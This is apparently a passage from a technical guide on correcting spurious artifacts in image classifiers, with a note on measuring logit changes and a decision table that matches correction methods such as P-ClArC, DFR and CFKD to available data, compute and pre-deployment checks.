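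A search for further artifacts should measure changes in the logit as well as count changed predictions. In a test with eight artifacts that all indicated the same class, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the other seven were enough to maintain it. Counting changed predictions found no artifacts in three of Alavi's five runs, while measuring the logit found all eight.

### A decision table

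Each row applies to a developer who has at least what it lists. Where several rows apply, the method that needs the fewest resources is worth trying first. The final check needs images that were not used to fit or choose the correction, preferably at least 100 per group.

| Examples of the artifact | Other data | Compute | Choice | Number to check before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can paste it into images | A few hundred clean images | Minutes | P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV from image pairs, applied conditionally if clean accuracy falls too far | Accuracy with the artifact pasted into every class, and clean accuracy |
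| A few dozen natural examples | Clean images of the same class | Minutes | P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV fitted within that class | Worst-group accuracy on newly collected images |
| None | A few hundred clean images whose heatmaps look right | Minutes | PCA-EGEM | Loss of clean accuracy (at most 1 to 5%), and how often the edited and original models disagree on new images |
| About 100 or more labelled images in every group | A pretrained network | Minutes | DFR on images held out from training | Worst-group accuracy |
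| Labelled examples within one class | The training data, and labelled validation images from every group | Hours | RR-ClArC, with P-ClArC as a baseline | Worst-group accuracy |
| The developer can remove it from images or vary it at random | The full training data | A full training run | Retraining on the changed images | Worst-group accuracy over all combinations of known artifacts |
| It appears in every image of one class and no others, and is hard to insert | The training data and an expert | Enough to train an image generator | CFKD, or retraining with new images of the missing groups | Accuracy on real images of the missing groups |
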